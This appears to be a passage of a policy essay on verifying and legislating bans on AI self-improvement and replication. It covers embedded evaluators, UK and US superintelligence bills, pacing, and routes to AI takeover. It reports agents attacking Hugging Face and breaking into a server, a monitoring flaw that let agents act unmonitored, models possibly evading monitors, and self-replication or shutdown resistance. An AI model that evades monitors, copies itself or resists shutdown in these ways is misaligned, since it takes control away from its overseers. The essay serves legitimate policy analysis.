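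The larger difficulty is that interviews and employment records show only what people are doing. In his talk, Scher called checking the research ban a "question mark" and said the small number of researchers helps only while humans do most of the research. Once AI systems do most of it, inspectors have to find out whether anyone is using a capable model for AI research, which he thinks is much harder. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were running on Anthropic's main internal platform, already six times the draft's estimate of technical staff at all the leading companies.

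The paper also concedes that it is much easier to verify that chips aren't being used to train a new model than to verify that an existing model running on them isn't doing dangerous work, such as research towards superintelligence. In August 2025 the MIRI team thought this didn't matter much, because existing models were not obviously good enough at research. A year later, Anthropic estimated that Claude led a quarter of the company's research and development.

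### What an inspector could see inside a company

American nuclear plants offer a model for the embedded auditors. Each commercial plant has two resident government inspectors, who walk around, read the daily logs and talk to the staff. An inspector at an AI company would have four main kinds of evidence.

If the company keeps complete logs of what its agents do, an inspector can take a sample of experiments and trace each one back to whoever proposed it. The logs can also reveal poor supervision, such as an engineer approving a forty-page plan eight seconds after receiving it. But the logs are too long for people to read in full. When METR and Redwood researchers investigated the attack on Hugging Face, they had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). One of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt,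 found that the agents' summaries often omitted key details and were sometimes wrong or overconfident.

Logs can also be incomplete. METR and Redwood each sent a researcher to OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August 2026 to test its system for monitoring agents. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found a flaw that could have let agents take hundreds of actions unmonitored. OpenAI said it had patched the problem in its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fix. METR (2026) had warned in June that a fall in observed misbehaviour might mean that models had learned to evade the monitors. METR thought that outsiders could not rule this out by testing a model before release, and would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

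**Compute allocation.** Sarma and colleagues, in their paper for RAND, wanted to know how much compute goes to experiments that AI directs. The natural place to look is a company's records of which jobs ran on which chips. These records are fairly hard to fake because the total must match the data centre's electricity use. Scher and colleagues would also have inspectors rerun some of the declared jobs to confirm the results. However, the records may not show who thought of an experiment, since an agent can launch a job from an engineer's account.

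Anthropic cannot trace every line of its code to an author, so a rule about AI's share of the work would rest on incomplete records. Under MIRI's rule, inspectors would not need those records. For training runs large enough to require approval, they would check that the code uses only approved methods, perhaps from a list. An unfamiliar method would be evidence of restricted research, whether a person or an AI invented it.

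**Staff testimony.** Researchers know whether they chose their last ten experiments or only approved ones an AI proposed. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that employees also alert evaluators to things they are missing. This evidence is reliable only if staff can speak freely. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported in October that OpenAI had dismissed three employees, two of whom believed they were fired over how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this and said they had broken its rules on sensitive information. One of the two says former colleagues are now afraid to talk.

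### The evaluators that companies promised to host

Governments have not sent inspectors of this kind into AI companies, but in September 2026 two companies promised to let in outside evaluators. Amodei said that Anthropic would host them, and Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* describes their access as comparable to an employee's. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also promised "employee-like access". At the end of the month, six technology companies signed a voluntary White House document that included a pledge to work with an independent auditor or evaluator, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

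Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports, citing people familiar with the negotiations over the terms, that as late as 5 October both companies wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish because they feared evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before decide what to publish, but that it reserved the right to approve reports from new ones.

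In September, Anthropic named Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consultancy Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Faculty was new to this role, and Anthropic said it was still settling what Faculty could see and how Faculty would report. Anthropic pays for the work and already runs a joint business group with Accenture. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

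OpenAI announced its first four assessors on 16 November: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, it offered access to some of the resources its own researchers use, including source code, training data, saved versions of models and monitoring systems. The terms differ considerably:

| Assessor | What it examines | Some of the conditions |
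|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert human control, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months; OpenAI chooses which staff they may speak to |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and the monitoring of agents | Narrower in scope than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December; no published results on internal-only models |
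| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says the pilot does not give Transluce "employee-like" access. OpenAI approves the team and decides on each request for more access. Transluce will take no payment, may report which requests OpenAI refused, and will give the unredacted findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo Research can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Von Arx points out that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, which would show what employees tell each other.

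Mowshowitz is glad that the programme exists, since nobody forced OpenAI to start it, but he considers Altman's pledge unfulfilled. That seems fair, because OpenAI says that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. The right to explain what an assessor could not see is also valuable. METR and Redwood lacked it in their summer pilot, where OpenAI received a 61-page report, the public got a summary, and the evaluators could not independently reveal what OpenAI had removed.

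For checking a ban on self-improvement, the four projects are limited more by their choice of questions than by their access. They all concern how models behave and whether safeguards work. None is designed to measure how much of OpenAI's research is done by AI or how much AI speeds it up. METR has studied this elsewhere, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Each participating company let METR test its most capable internal models and shared non-public information about how it used AI internally and how quickly its models were progressing. A regulator would need roughly this evidence, but the companies provided it voluntarily and decided which non-public information METR could disclose.

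### What outsiders can check

A regulator without access to a company could enforce part of a replication ban and very little of a self-improvement ban.

| What the regulator wants to know | From outside | From inside |
|---|---|---|
| Has a model copied itself to someone else's computer? | Yes, if the computer's owner or a network operator notices | Perhaps, from records of outgoing data |
| Is an unapproved copy running on the company's own computers? | No | Yes, from a complete inventory of running models |
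| Is a model able to copy itself? | Partly, by testing released models | Yes, including unreleased models and their access to their own weights |
| How fast are models improving? | Only for released models | For all models |
| How much of the research does AI do? | No, except from what the company reports | Roughly, from logs, compute records and staff |
| Does a training run use a banned method? | Rarely, unless someone publishes or reports it | Yes, if the inspector understands the code |

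A copy that spreads beyond the company has to run on someone else's machine, and the owner has no reason to protect the developer. Hugging Face noticed its intruders and locked them out. Outside testers can also measure a model's ability to replicate, as Air and colleagues did when they had Claude install another company's model. They could not test whether Claude can reach its own weights, because that depends on Anthropic's internal security. Only insiders could see a rogue deployment on the developer's own machines, and they can miss things too, as OpenAI did when it overlooked a saved version of the model it thought it had shut down.

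A self-improvement ban has no equivalent of the machine's owner, because everything that would prove a breach, from the agents' transcripts to the engineer who stopped reading them, is inside the company. Outsiders can follow the benchmark scores of released models, but Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, expected companies to use their most advanced systems internally first. METR's finding that Anthropic's acceleration came from unreleased models supports this. Anyone relying on public scores would learn about a forbidden research programme only when the company chose to release what it had built.

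## The bills of 2026 in Britain and the United States, and the case for pacing

A regulator can hardly enforce a self-improvement ban from outside a company, so it needs a legal right to enter. In September 2026, legislators in Britain and the United States put forward three proposals that would create such a right. Two would prohibit superintelligence, and the third would prohibit AI models that improve themselves.

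### The three proposals

Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill on 8 September under the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbencher make a short case for a new law (Stan 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). ControlAI wrote the bill with help from Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer, and took several ideas from Narrow Path. ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, a full draft in 42 clauses, predates the bill's introduction. Apart from small points of grammar, its definition of superintelligence is the same as the one quoted in September in Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*.

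Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that the government had declined to support the bill but was exploring narrower measures against national security risks. More than 70 MPs and peers, 15 of them former ministers, then urged the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back the bill. Parliament scheduled the second reading, a bill's first full debate, for 13 November. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* judged the bill unlikely to get much further without government backing.

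On 30 November Burnham told MPs that the prospect of AI building better AI without people "has come a lot closer in recent months", as the Associated Press's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reported. He proposed four international guardrails, set out in 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. They concern human control, openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and public benefit, but do not prohibit any kind of AI.

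In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493) on 23 September, and Representative Greg Casar introduced the House version (H.R. 10538) the next day, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. Both versions went to committees. The Associated Press's *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* described the bill as unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress. Democrats take over the House in January 2027, and Yassamin Ansari, who helped introduce the House bill, wants it at the top of the party's agenda from the first day. The sponsors would have to reintroduce it, because unpassed bills lapse when a Congress ends.

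Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman whose district covers part of Silicon Valley, announced his Human Control Over AI Act on 28 September by giving CNBC a summary. Stan (2026) had not seen the bill itself when writing *'Civilizational extinction risk'*. Khanna also supports the Sanders-Casar bill.

| | Sobel (UK) | Sanders and Casar (US) | Khanna (US) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis for the details | Full draft | Sponsors' summary and press accounts of the bill | Summary given to CNBC |
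| Main prohibition | Developing, deploying or operating superintelligence | Developing or deploying superintelligence | Models that recursively improve themselves, until an agency approves |
| Further restrictions | Named precursors, including automated AI research | A pause on all advanced AI until safety rules exist | Licences to train and deploy frontier models |
| Copying | Not named | Not named | Not named, but rules against escape |
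| Resistance to shutdown | Not named | An agency supervises removal of the ability | Models may not change their own shutdown controls |
| Enforcement | Home Secretary | New Department of Artificial Intelligence | New federal agency |
| Heaviest penalty | Life imprisonment; for companies, a fine of 10% of turnover or £18 million, whichever is greater | 20 years in prison; for companies, dissolution | Criminal penalties, with no length reported |
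| Status in early December 2026 | Introduced, without government support | In committee in both chambers | Announced, with no bill number reported |

Khanna's proposal is the purest function ban, because it would allow a model of any ability that doesn't improve itself or tamper with its own controls. The Sanders-Casar bill is a general-capability ban. Sobel's bill prohibits a result, a system that could overpower the state, and also some of the functions that might lead to it.

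### What counts as superintelligence

The British draft defines an AI system as superintelligent if it can seriously damage the country's security because it is able to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. The definition does not refer to intelligence, so a program that could only disable military communications might meet it, while a system that outdid every living scientist would not unless its abilities also let it defeat or get round those authorities.

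*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, gives two alternative tests for superintelligence. A system meets the first if its capabilities "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or if someone could easily modify it to reach that level. It meets the second if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, which includes overthrowing or undermining the US government.

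But The Standard and the Associated Press both describe the House bill as covering AI that *surpasses* human cognitive abilities, which The Standard specifies as abilities across most fields. If the bill instead says "match", the permanent ban covers AI about as good as people at a wide range of mental work, and a prosecutor could argue that some models of 2026 already met that standard. If the AI must surpass people in most fields, the ban covers only systems that most experts would place in the future. On either wording, the bill would also need to say which people it means, since matching the average adult at law or chemistry is far easier than matching a professional.

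The campaign behind the British bill has also used another definition. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, a separate proposal for emergency shutdown powers, describes superintelligence as AI that can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability". On a literal reading, a system must be able to do all three, so the amendment covers fewer systems than the bill. An AI that could paralyse the police but stayed under its operator's control would be superintelligent only under the bill. According to Mondaq, the government has rejected the idea of a kill switch.

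### Why an outcome is not enough

According to Mondaq, Sobel's bill defines superintelligent AI by its outcomes. A general legal objection to offences of this kind is that people should be able to tell beforehand whether an act is a crime. Article 7 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects this principle, and American courts can strike down a criminal law as too vague if it gives ordinary people no fair warning.

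The law forbids a system able to defeat the armed forces or the police, but a developer about to start a large training run can't tell whether it will produce one, because nobody can predict which skills will emerge. Tests on the finished model could reveal some abilities but could not rule out others. The only conclusive proof would be for the system to defeat the authorities, and by then it might be too late to prosecute anyone. The definition therefore gives a careful developer little warning and the public little protection.

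The usual remedy is to prohibit earlier steps that people can recognise as they take them. English law, for example, punishes making explosives in suspicious circumstances even if nothing explodes. A law meant to prevent superintelligence would similarly prohibit a list of precursors, and the choice of precursors would determine most of its practical effect.

The British draft partly answers the objection in another way, by making it a crime to run a "reckless" risk of developing superintelligence. A court would ask what a reasonable developer with the same knowledge and resources would have done. Judges and juries know roughly how a reasonable driver or builder behaves, but there is no settled practice for training models near the limit of what is known, and the companies disagree about where the danger begins.

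### The precursors in the British draft

The draft lists compute as a precursor resource. The Home Secretary would register the main suppliers, who would have to record who uses their chips, how much and for what purpose, as far as they know. The draft itself sets no limit on the compute a developer may use.

It also names four precursor skills that regulations must cover: hacking, manipulating people into harmful acts, obtaining money, and developing dangerous technology such as biological weapons. A system counts as having a skill only if it can exercise it independently. It can still count as independent if a person's involvement is "nominal or perfunctory", or if the person merely supplies resources or follows the system's instructions.

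The law would restrict what developers do to improve these skills, though having one would not be an offence. Developers would have to follow precautions set by the Home Secretary, such as filtering the training data and not rewarding a model for behaviour that builds the skill. At least every six months, the Home Secretary would have to review an assessment, laid before Parliament, of how each precaution is supposed to reduce the risk. These rules would give developers clear notice, which the definition of superintelligence does not.

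Clause 7 is more severe. It treats activities designed to produce a "material" improvement in a precursor skill as activities designed to facilitate the development of superintelligence, for which the maximum sentence is life. A security firm might, for example, train an agent to break into its customers' networks and find their weaknesses before criminals do. Because the agent works without human direction, the firm would be deliberately improving a listed skill, and the draft rules out a defence based on the benefits the firm intended. Unless a court read the clause narrowly, developing this useful and fairly ordinary product would be among the most serious crimes in English law.

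The skills may also improve when nobody is trying to improve them, so the draft requires the Home Secretary to regulate abilities that are likely to carry over into a listed skill. Writing software is an obvious candidate, because an agent that understands code well is better at finding flaws in it. If someone's work has led to a material improvement in a listed skill, the draft presumes that the work carried a substantial risk of developing superintelligence. This presumption might apply to almost every new general-purpose model, though the prosecution would still have to prove that the developer failed to consider the risk properly or went ahead when a reasonable person would not have.

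That effect is hard to reconcile with the campaign's stated aims. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, Miotti writes that the draft ControlAI has shared with members of the US Congress would prohibit superintelligence while other AI development continues. If the American draft resembles the British one, it might also prohibit making a general model much better at programming.

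### When AI-assisted coding would be lawful

The British draft deals with self-improvement separately. It calls automated AI research an "accelerant", an objective that would make superintelligence significantly more likely or feasible if achieved. Intentionally pursuing it is an offence with the same maximum penalties as building superintelligence.

The objective is to have AI systems do AI research "to a substantial extent" while acting with "material autonomy". An AI system has material autonomy if two conditions hold:

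- It determines or materially influences the objectives, agenda, designs or methods of the research.
- No person specified or approved them before each material stage.

AI-assisted coding under human review is therefore lawful as long as the review comes early enough. If an engineer decides what to build, has a model write the code and checks it before using it, a person has approved the design in advance, whether the model wrote 5% of the lines or 95%. The OpenAI researcher whom Miotti called an edge case in 2024 would be acting lawfully. So would a company whose current model helped a great deal with the next one, provided that people approved each stage, although A Narrow Path would have prohibited this.

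In other respects the draft is stricter than the plan it grew out of. Its list of research activities includes designing specialised AI chips, which Miotti had left out of the 2024 rule. It also refers to AI systems in the plural, so a company could not escape liability by dividing the research among several models that each did a modest part. The offence is to pursue an objective, so a company could be guilty without achieving it. If a company publicly announced a project to build a fully autonomous AI researcher, the announcement would give the prosecution most of the evidence it needed.

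Timing is the main difficulty for current practice. Suppose an engineer gives an agent a goal in the evening, the agent runs fifty experiments overnight, choosing each in light of the last, and the engineer first reviews the work in the morning. The engineer specified the objective but not the methods. The draft requires approval of objectives, agenda, designs "or" methods, and it is unclear whether approving one of them is enough. If one is not enough, much of the work that Anthropic rated as led by Claude in August could be unlawful if done in Britain. The company could comply by having an engineer approve a range of experiments before leaving for the night, but the courts would have to decide how wide that range could be.

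The draft also has a weak point. For the four skills, it discounts nominal or perfunctory human involvement, but the definition of material autonomy contains only the words "specified or approved by a natural person". Read literally, an engineer's approval of a forty-page plan after eight seconds would count. A judge might be willing to read the missing exclusion into the definition, but defence counsel could argue that the drafters left it out deliberately, since they included it elsewhere in the bill. Copying the exclusion into the definition would close the gap.

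Under the Sanders-Casar bill, whether a person or an AI wrote the code matters much less. The Standard reports that the House version defines an advanced AI system as one trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, a figure that the head of the new department would adjust every year. During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune such a system, or deploy one that was not yet released. An engineer could presumably still use an assistant already on the market to write code for a smaller model. Training a covered model would be illegal even if a person had written all the code. The pause resembles MIRI's Article VIII, which also treats human and AI researchers alike.

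The permanent part of the bill is less clear. The Standard says it would also restrict systems that could help create superintelligence, and a very good coding assistant is arguably one of them. The sponsors' summary does not mention such systems, self-improvement or human review, though it says the new agency would monitor frontier systems for dangerous capabilities throughout their life. Khanna nonetheless said on television that the measure would target recursive self-improvement, according to IANS's *Congressman Ro Khanna seeks US-China AI treaty*.

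In the same interview, Khanna defined what he wants to ban as "AI that isn't being trained anymore by human beings", and said companies could not do this yet. Under that definition, his bill would allow AI-assisted coding and nearly everything else that AI companies say they do now. But the bill's summary refers to models that "recursively self-improve", a phrase the Future of Life Institute already applies to Anthropic's current work. An American court would probably prefer the narrower meaning, because judges resolve real doubt about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. If Congress left the term undefined, though, the agency that wrote the detailed rules could still choose a wider one.

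| Practice | British draft | Sanders-Casar bill during the pause | Khanna's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model writes a training script, and an engineer checks it before running it | Lawful | Lawful only if it trains a model below the threshold | Lawful |
| An agent chooses and runs experiments overnight, and an engineer reads the results afterwards | Possibly an offence, if this is a substantial part of the research | Lawful only on models below the threshold | Probably lawful |
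| An agent writes the whole research plan, and an engineer approves it unread | Probably lawful | Lawful only on models below the threshold | Unclear |
| AI systems design and train a successor with nobody involved | An offence | Unlawful if the successor is above the threshold | Unlawful without the agency's approval |

### Copying and resistance to shutdown

When Sobel presented his bill to the Commons, he described superintelligence as an entity "capable of improving itself, replicating itself and resisting attempts to shut it down", Out-Law reported. Of these abilities, only self-improvement has its own provision in the draft. Replication and resistance to shutdown are not among the precursor skills, although both are much easier to describe than human manipulation, which has a long paragraph of exceptions and qualifications.

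The draft does cover two ways an agent might get computers for its copies. Palisade's agents broke into a server after a single prompt, which looks like the independent hacking skill, and an agent that earned money and rented machines would have the financial one. But an agent that quietly started extra copies of itself on its developer's own servers would need neither skill. The Home Secretary could add replication to the list by regulation, if Parliament approved. In late November the former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warned of severe hacking incidents in the coming year that could involve self-replicating AI worms, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. If he is right, replication should be added soon.

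The two American summaries don't mention copying either. Khanna's comes closer, with standards for isolated test environments and controls to stop models "escaping labs and roaming the internet", as Stan puts it. These would cover an agent that left the lab to install itself elsewhere, but not one that copied itself inside the lab.

The two American proposals address shutdown differently. Sanders and Casar treat subverting shutdown commands as a dangerous capability, and the agency they propose would supervise its removal. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* describes the bill more strongly, as prohibiting any system that has the capability. Khanna's bill would prohibit models that change their own shutdown controls without human involvement.

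Removing the ability may be close to impossible in a useful coding agent, because an agent that can restart a crashed service or edit a configuration file has the skills to keep itself running. A developer could more realistically put the switch on a machine that the agent cannot reach, but it is unclear whether the agency would accept this as removal. Khanna's rule concerns an act, so logs of the controls could show whether anyone or anything had altered them. As usual with such rules, a breach could be proved only after it happened. His bill reduces this drawback by making it a crime for employees to disable kill switches, logging or containment, which protects the equipment needed to detect a breach by the model.

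### Inspectors and penalties

The British draft would give inspectors more power than any company has offered its evaluators. They could enter business premises, demand records and explanations, and require a company to let them operate its AI systems. They could also order the company not to watch the tests or keep the detailed results, so that it could not train the next model to pass. They could not enter private homes, even to inspect a hobbyist's chips. The Home Secretary could suspend an activity on reasonable suspicion of a breach, and could delegate enforcement to another public body.

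Anyone who takes part in an offence could face the same charge as the company. Individuals have a defence only if they show that they acted without intention, had no reasonable way of knowing, and took all reasonable steps. An engineer at a company openly pursuing automated research could hardly claim ignorance. The court must consider the person's role when sentencing, and the draft promises protection for whistleblowers and people who report accidents. A few of the draft's cross-references are wrong. For instance, the penalty for ignoring the precautions refers to a duty that falls on the Home Secretary.

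The law would apply only where a substantial part of the work takes place in Britain, although people abroad who direct that work could also be guilty. Of the leading companies, Google DeepMind, based in London, would be the most exposed, while the research that Anthropic and OpenAI describe in their reports takes place mostly in America. Because the law's reach is limited, the draft also requires the Home Secretary to seek a worldwide ban and to convene a ministerial meeting on the subject every six months.

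Under the American Sanders-Casar bill, a company could face what the sponsors call the corporate death penalty, which MeriTalk explains as forced dissolution and the cancellation of its charter. Individuals could face up to 20 years in prison, which the sponsors compare with the existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Others could be banned from the industry for ten years. The new department would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence.

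Khanna's bill would place independent auditors in every frontier laboratory, who would report directly to the new agency. This would change who controls the evidence, since OpenAI now chooses its assessors and the scope of their work. Companies would also need extensive liability insurance before releasing a model. It is doubtful that any insurer could price the risk of losing control of AI, and if none would cover it, this requirement might be more restrictive than the ban.

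Severe penalties are hard to enforce when definitions are vague. A judge asked to imprison someone for life when the case depends on the word "material" will look for reasons to interpret it narrowly, and companies will know that. A modest fine for failing to record who approved each experiment would be easier to impose and might prevent more violations.

### The case for pacing

Other people who take the danger seriously want governments and companies to be able to control the speed of AI development without permanently banning its end point. Amodei named this approach in his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for outside evaluators inside companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. A sequel in November proposed principles for legislation, which according to IBTimes UK include risk assessments, testing and auditing, independent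 evaluators, and measures to manage the pace of frontier development.

The letter *Pacing the Frontier* likewise asks for the ability to slow down in a coordinated way. In August the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, had proposed setting thresholds and redirecting resources when AI crosses them. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, also argues for policy short of a ban.

Before they can slow down together, the leading companies must agree on the signs that would justify a slowdown, each must be able to check whether the others have complied, and someone must have the authority to start and end it. They can make these arrangements without slowing down yet. A ban would need most of the same arrangements, since verifying that a rival has stopped for good is at least as hard as verifying that it has stopped for a month. An advocate of a ban could therefore support pacing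 as preparation.

Two proposals of 2026 show what pacing might look like in law. In Britain, the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* on 18 November 2026. The committee wants a new regulator with the power to pause high-risk training and testing, delay or prohibit deployment, and suspend services whose risks nobody can control, as Society for Computers & Law's *Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* reports. Ministers would decide how much risk society should accept, and the safeguards would apply while a company is still developing a system. The regulator would need to show only that the risk was too high, not that the system was superintelligent, which is a looser test and gives officials more discretion.

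The American counterpart is the AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in July by Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican. Companies would have to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful systems and report serious incidents within 15 days, and the Department of Homeland Security could then order a slowdown or a shutdown. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill covers only systems offered to third parties and excludes incidents during structured testing. The attack on Hugging Face, which prompted the bill, might not have counted, because it began in a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. The bill also covers a system only if its developer earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. A company that kept its best model for its own research would be exempt, even if that model was rapidly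 improving its successors.

Miotti's main objection to pacing is that slowing the path to superintelligence "would do nothing to mitigate the extinction threat". A simple calculation supports part of his objection. Suppose a dangerous system is twelve rounds of AI-assisted improvement away, and the compulsory wait between rounds takes up nearly all the time. With the two-week wait that Amodei adopted, the company reaches that system in about five and a half months. With the 90 days at the upper end of his recommendation, it reaches the same system in almost three years.

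But "nothing" is too strong, because three years might be enough to pass a law, train inspectors and find out whether anyone can control such a system, though five months would not be. A Narrow Path itself proposed a 20-year delay. Miotti's objection is more convincing against a slowdown that can end without any condition being met. If companies resume after a fixed wait, the delay will have improved safety only if somebody used the time well.

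The Sanders camp instead complains that companies cannot be trusted to pace themselves. According to MeriTalk, Sanders's office said that AI companies promised to pause if their technology outran their safeguards, but that "none of these companies have taken meaningful steps" to do so. "None" is unfair given OpenAI's partial halt in August, but OpenAI decided for itself when to resume, and Anthropic had withdrawn its unconditional pledge to pause. The complaint does not apply to pacing by law, which the Commons committee proposes and Amodei's principles for legislation appear to support.

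The main objection to a ban is that it permanently criminalizes something nobody can yet identify. A regulator that paces development can start with what it can observe, such as an escape from a test environment or a sudden rise in hacking scores, and revise its rules when it turns out to be wrong. A criminal ban has to define the crime first. If the definition is too wide, it stops a security firm's useful agent, and if it is too narrow, a company can legally build the dangerous system. This is a good objection to the British draft's definition of superintelligence, but a weaker one to the clause on automated research, because a company would know before each stage whether anyone had approved it.

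Pacing has measurement problems of its own. A rule that triggers a slowdown when AI doubles the speed of research works only if the doubling can be detected, and METR's estimate for Anthropic was too wide to settle whether the doubling had happened there. An incident could be the trigger instead, but then the slowdown would start after something had gone wrong.

Critics of both approaches say that any American slowdown would weaken the country against its competitors, according to The Standard. Khanna takes this concern more seriously than most supporters of a ban. At a hearing reported on 4 December, he called losing the AI race to China "an economic and national security nightmare", and he wants global pauses on both self-improvement and human-level AI, with verification that China complies (IANS's *US lawmaker Ro Khanna urges global pause on AGI and self-improving AI*). One argument for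 trying a temporary slowdown first is that it is easier to reverse than a ban if a rival cheats, though it is also easier to abandon under commercial pressure.

The two approaches overlap more than their advocates' language suggests. Sobel's bill includes a strong pacing power that would let the Home Secretary order a company to stop an activity for up to six months, and renew the order, because a dangerous skill was approaching a worrying level, even if the company had broken no law. Khanna's prohibition would last only until federal safeguards exist and an agency approves, which is close to pacing. Sanders and Casar's bill combines a temporary pause with a permanent ban. The bills differ mainly in what happens once the safeguards are ready. Khanna's would let a company apply to build self-improving AI, while the other two would keep superintelligence illegal however good the safeguards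 became.

In Washington, neither approach had enough support at the end of 2026. The Standard cites an executive order from the Trump administration that rules out mandatory licensing before companies release new models. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, said in September that he hoped any guardrails would be voluntary, according to Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI*. The Democratic majority that takes over the House in January can bring any of these bills to a vote there, but a bill would still need to pass the Senate and get either the president's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

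## Whether the banned functions are the routes to AI takeover

The British and American bills forbid different things, and the choice between them depends on how a takeover would come about. A ban on AI systems improving or copying themselves can prevent only those takeovers that need one of these steps. Five scenarios can serve as tests:

- An improvement loop runs away inside an AI company.
- Rogue copies of an AI spread across the internet.
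- AI systems that people trust and use everywhere gain power without ever copying or improving themselves.
- Human researchers reach a dangerous level of ability by scaling alone.
- A small group of people seizes power with AI.

If people use AI to seize power, that is not strictly an AI takeover, because somebody still controls the AI. But everyone else might find it just as hard to undo, and many of the same rules would apply.

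This section compares three rules. A self-improvement ban forbids AI systems from doing AI research unless people approve each stage, roughly as in the British draft. A replication ban forbids AI systems from starting copies of themselves without their operator's approval. A cap forbids any system above a set level of general ability. Each rule may block a scenario, delay it or miss it. The comparison assumes that companies obey the rules, since a rule that targets the wrong thing fails even when everyone complies.

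### A runaway loop inside a company

In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) suppose that a company has AI able to do every part of AI research, from choosing the question to judging the result. They argue that the company would not need new chips, because better network designs, training methods, data and scaffolding would get more out of the chips it already had. This is their answer to sceptics of an intelligence explosion, who usually point to hardware as the obstacle because nobody can build a chip factory in a few weeks. According to Forethought, the research organisation that published the paper, the company could also soon run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human ones.

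Whether progress would then keep speeding up depends on two opposing effects. Better software lets the same chips do more research, but researchers find the easy improvements first, so each further improvement takes more work. Eth and Davidson's model combines the two effects in one number, *r*, which is how many times software quality doubles each time total research effort to date doubles.

If *r* is 1.2, each doubling of software quality takes 1/1.2, or 0.83, doublings of cumulative effort. Total effort must therefore grow by a factor of 2^0.83, about 1.78, so each doubling takes 1.78 times as much work as the one before. But each doubling also lets the AI researchers do twice as much work in a day, so the next one takes 1.78 ÷ 2, or 0.89, times as long. In general, each doubling takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the last.

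| *r* | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings if the first takes a month |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.19 times as long | About 25 months |
| 1 | The same | 10 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times as long | About 6 months |
| 2 | 0.71 times as long | About 3 months |

Ten doublings would make the software about a thousand times as good on the same chips. (The *r* in Ord's equation is a different quantity, equal to 2 − 1/*r* in this notation, but both pass 1 at the same point.)

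The formula also gives a rough estimate of a self-improvement ban's effect. If AI did none of the research and the number of human researchers stayed the same, each doubling would take 2^(1/*r*) times as long as the last, or 1.78 times as long at *r* = 1.2. Progress would slow quickly unless companies kept adding people and chips, as they have until now.

Much therefore depends on whether *r* is above 1. Eth and Davidson compare how fast AI software has improved with how fast the research effort behind it has grown, and conclude that *r* is probably above 1. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill are more cautious in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. In computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, estimates of *r* give a substantial chance that it exceeds 1, but the uncertainty ranges extend well below 1. The data are also poor, because counts of published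 papers miss ideas that move from one field to another, and counts of a company's staff miss everything it learns from outside. Ho and Whitfill want companies to run experiments instead.

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Thomas Houlden give about a 60% chance that such an explosion would compress more than three years of progress into less than one, and about 20% that it would compress more than ten. Both figures are guesses that assume AI already does all the research.

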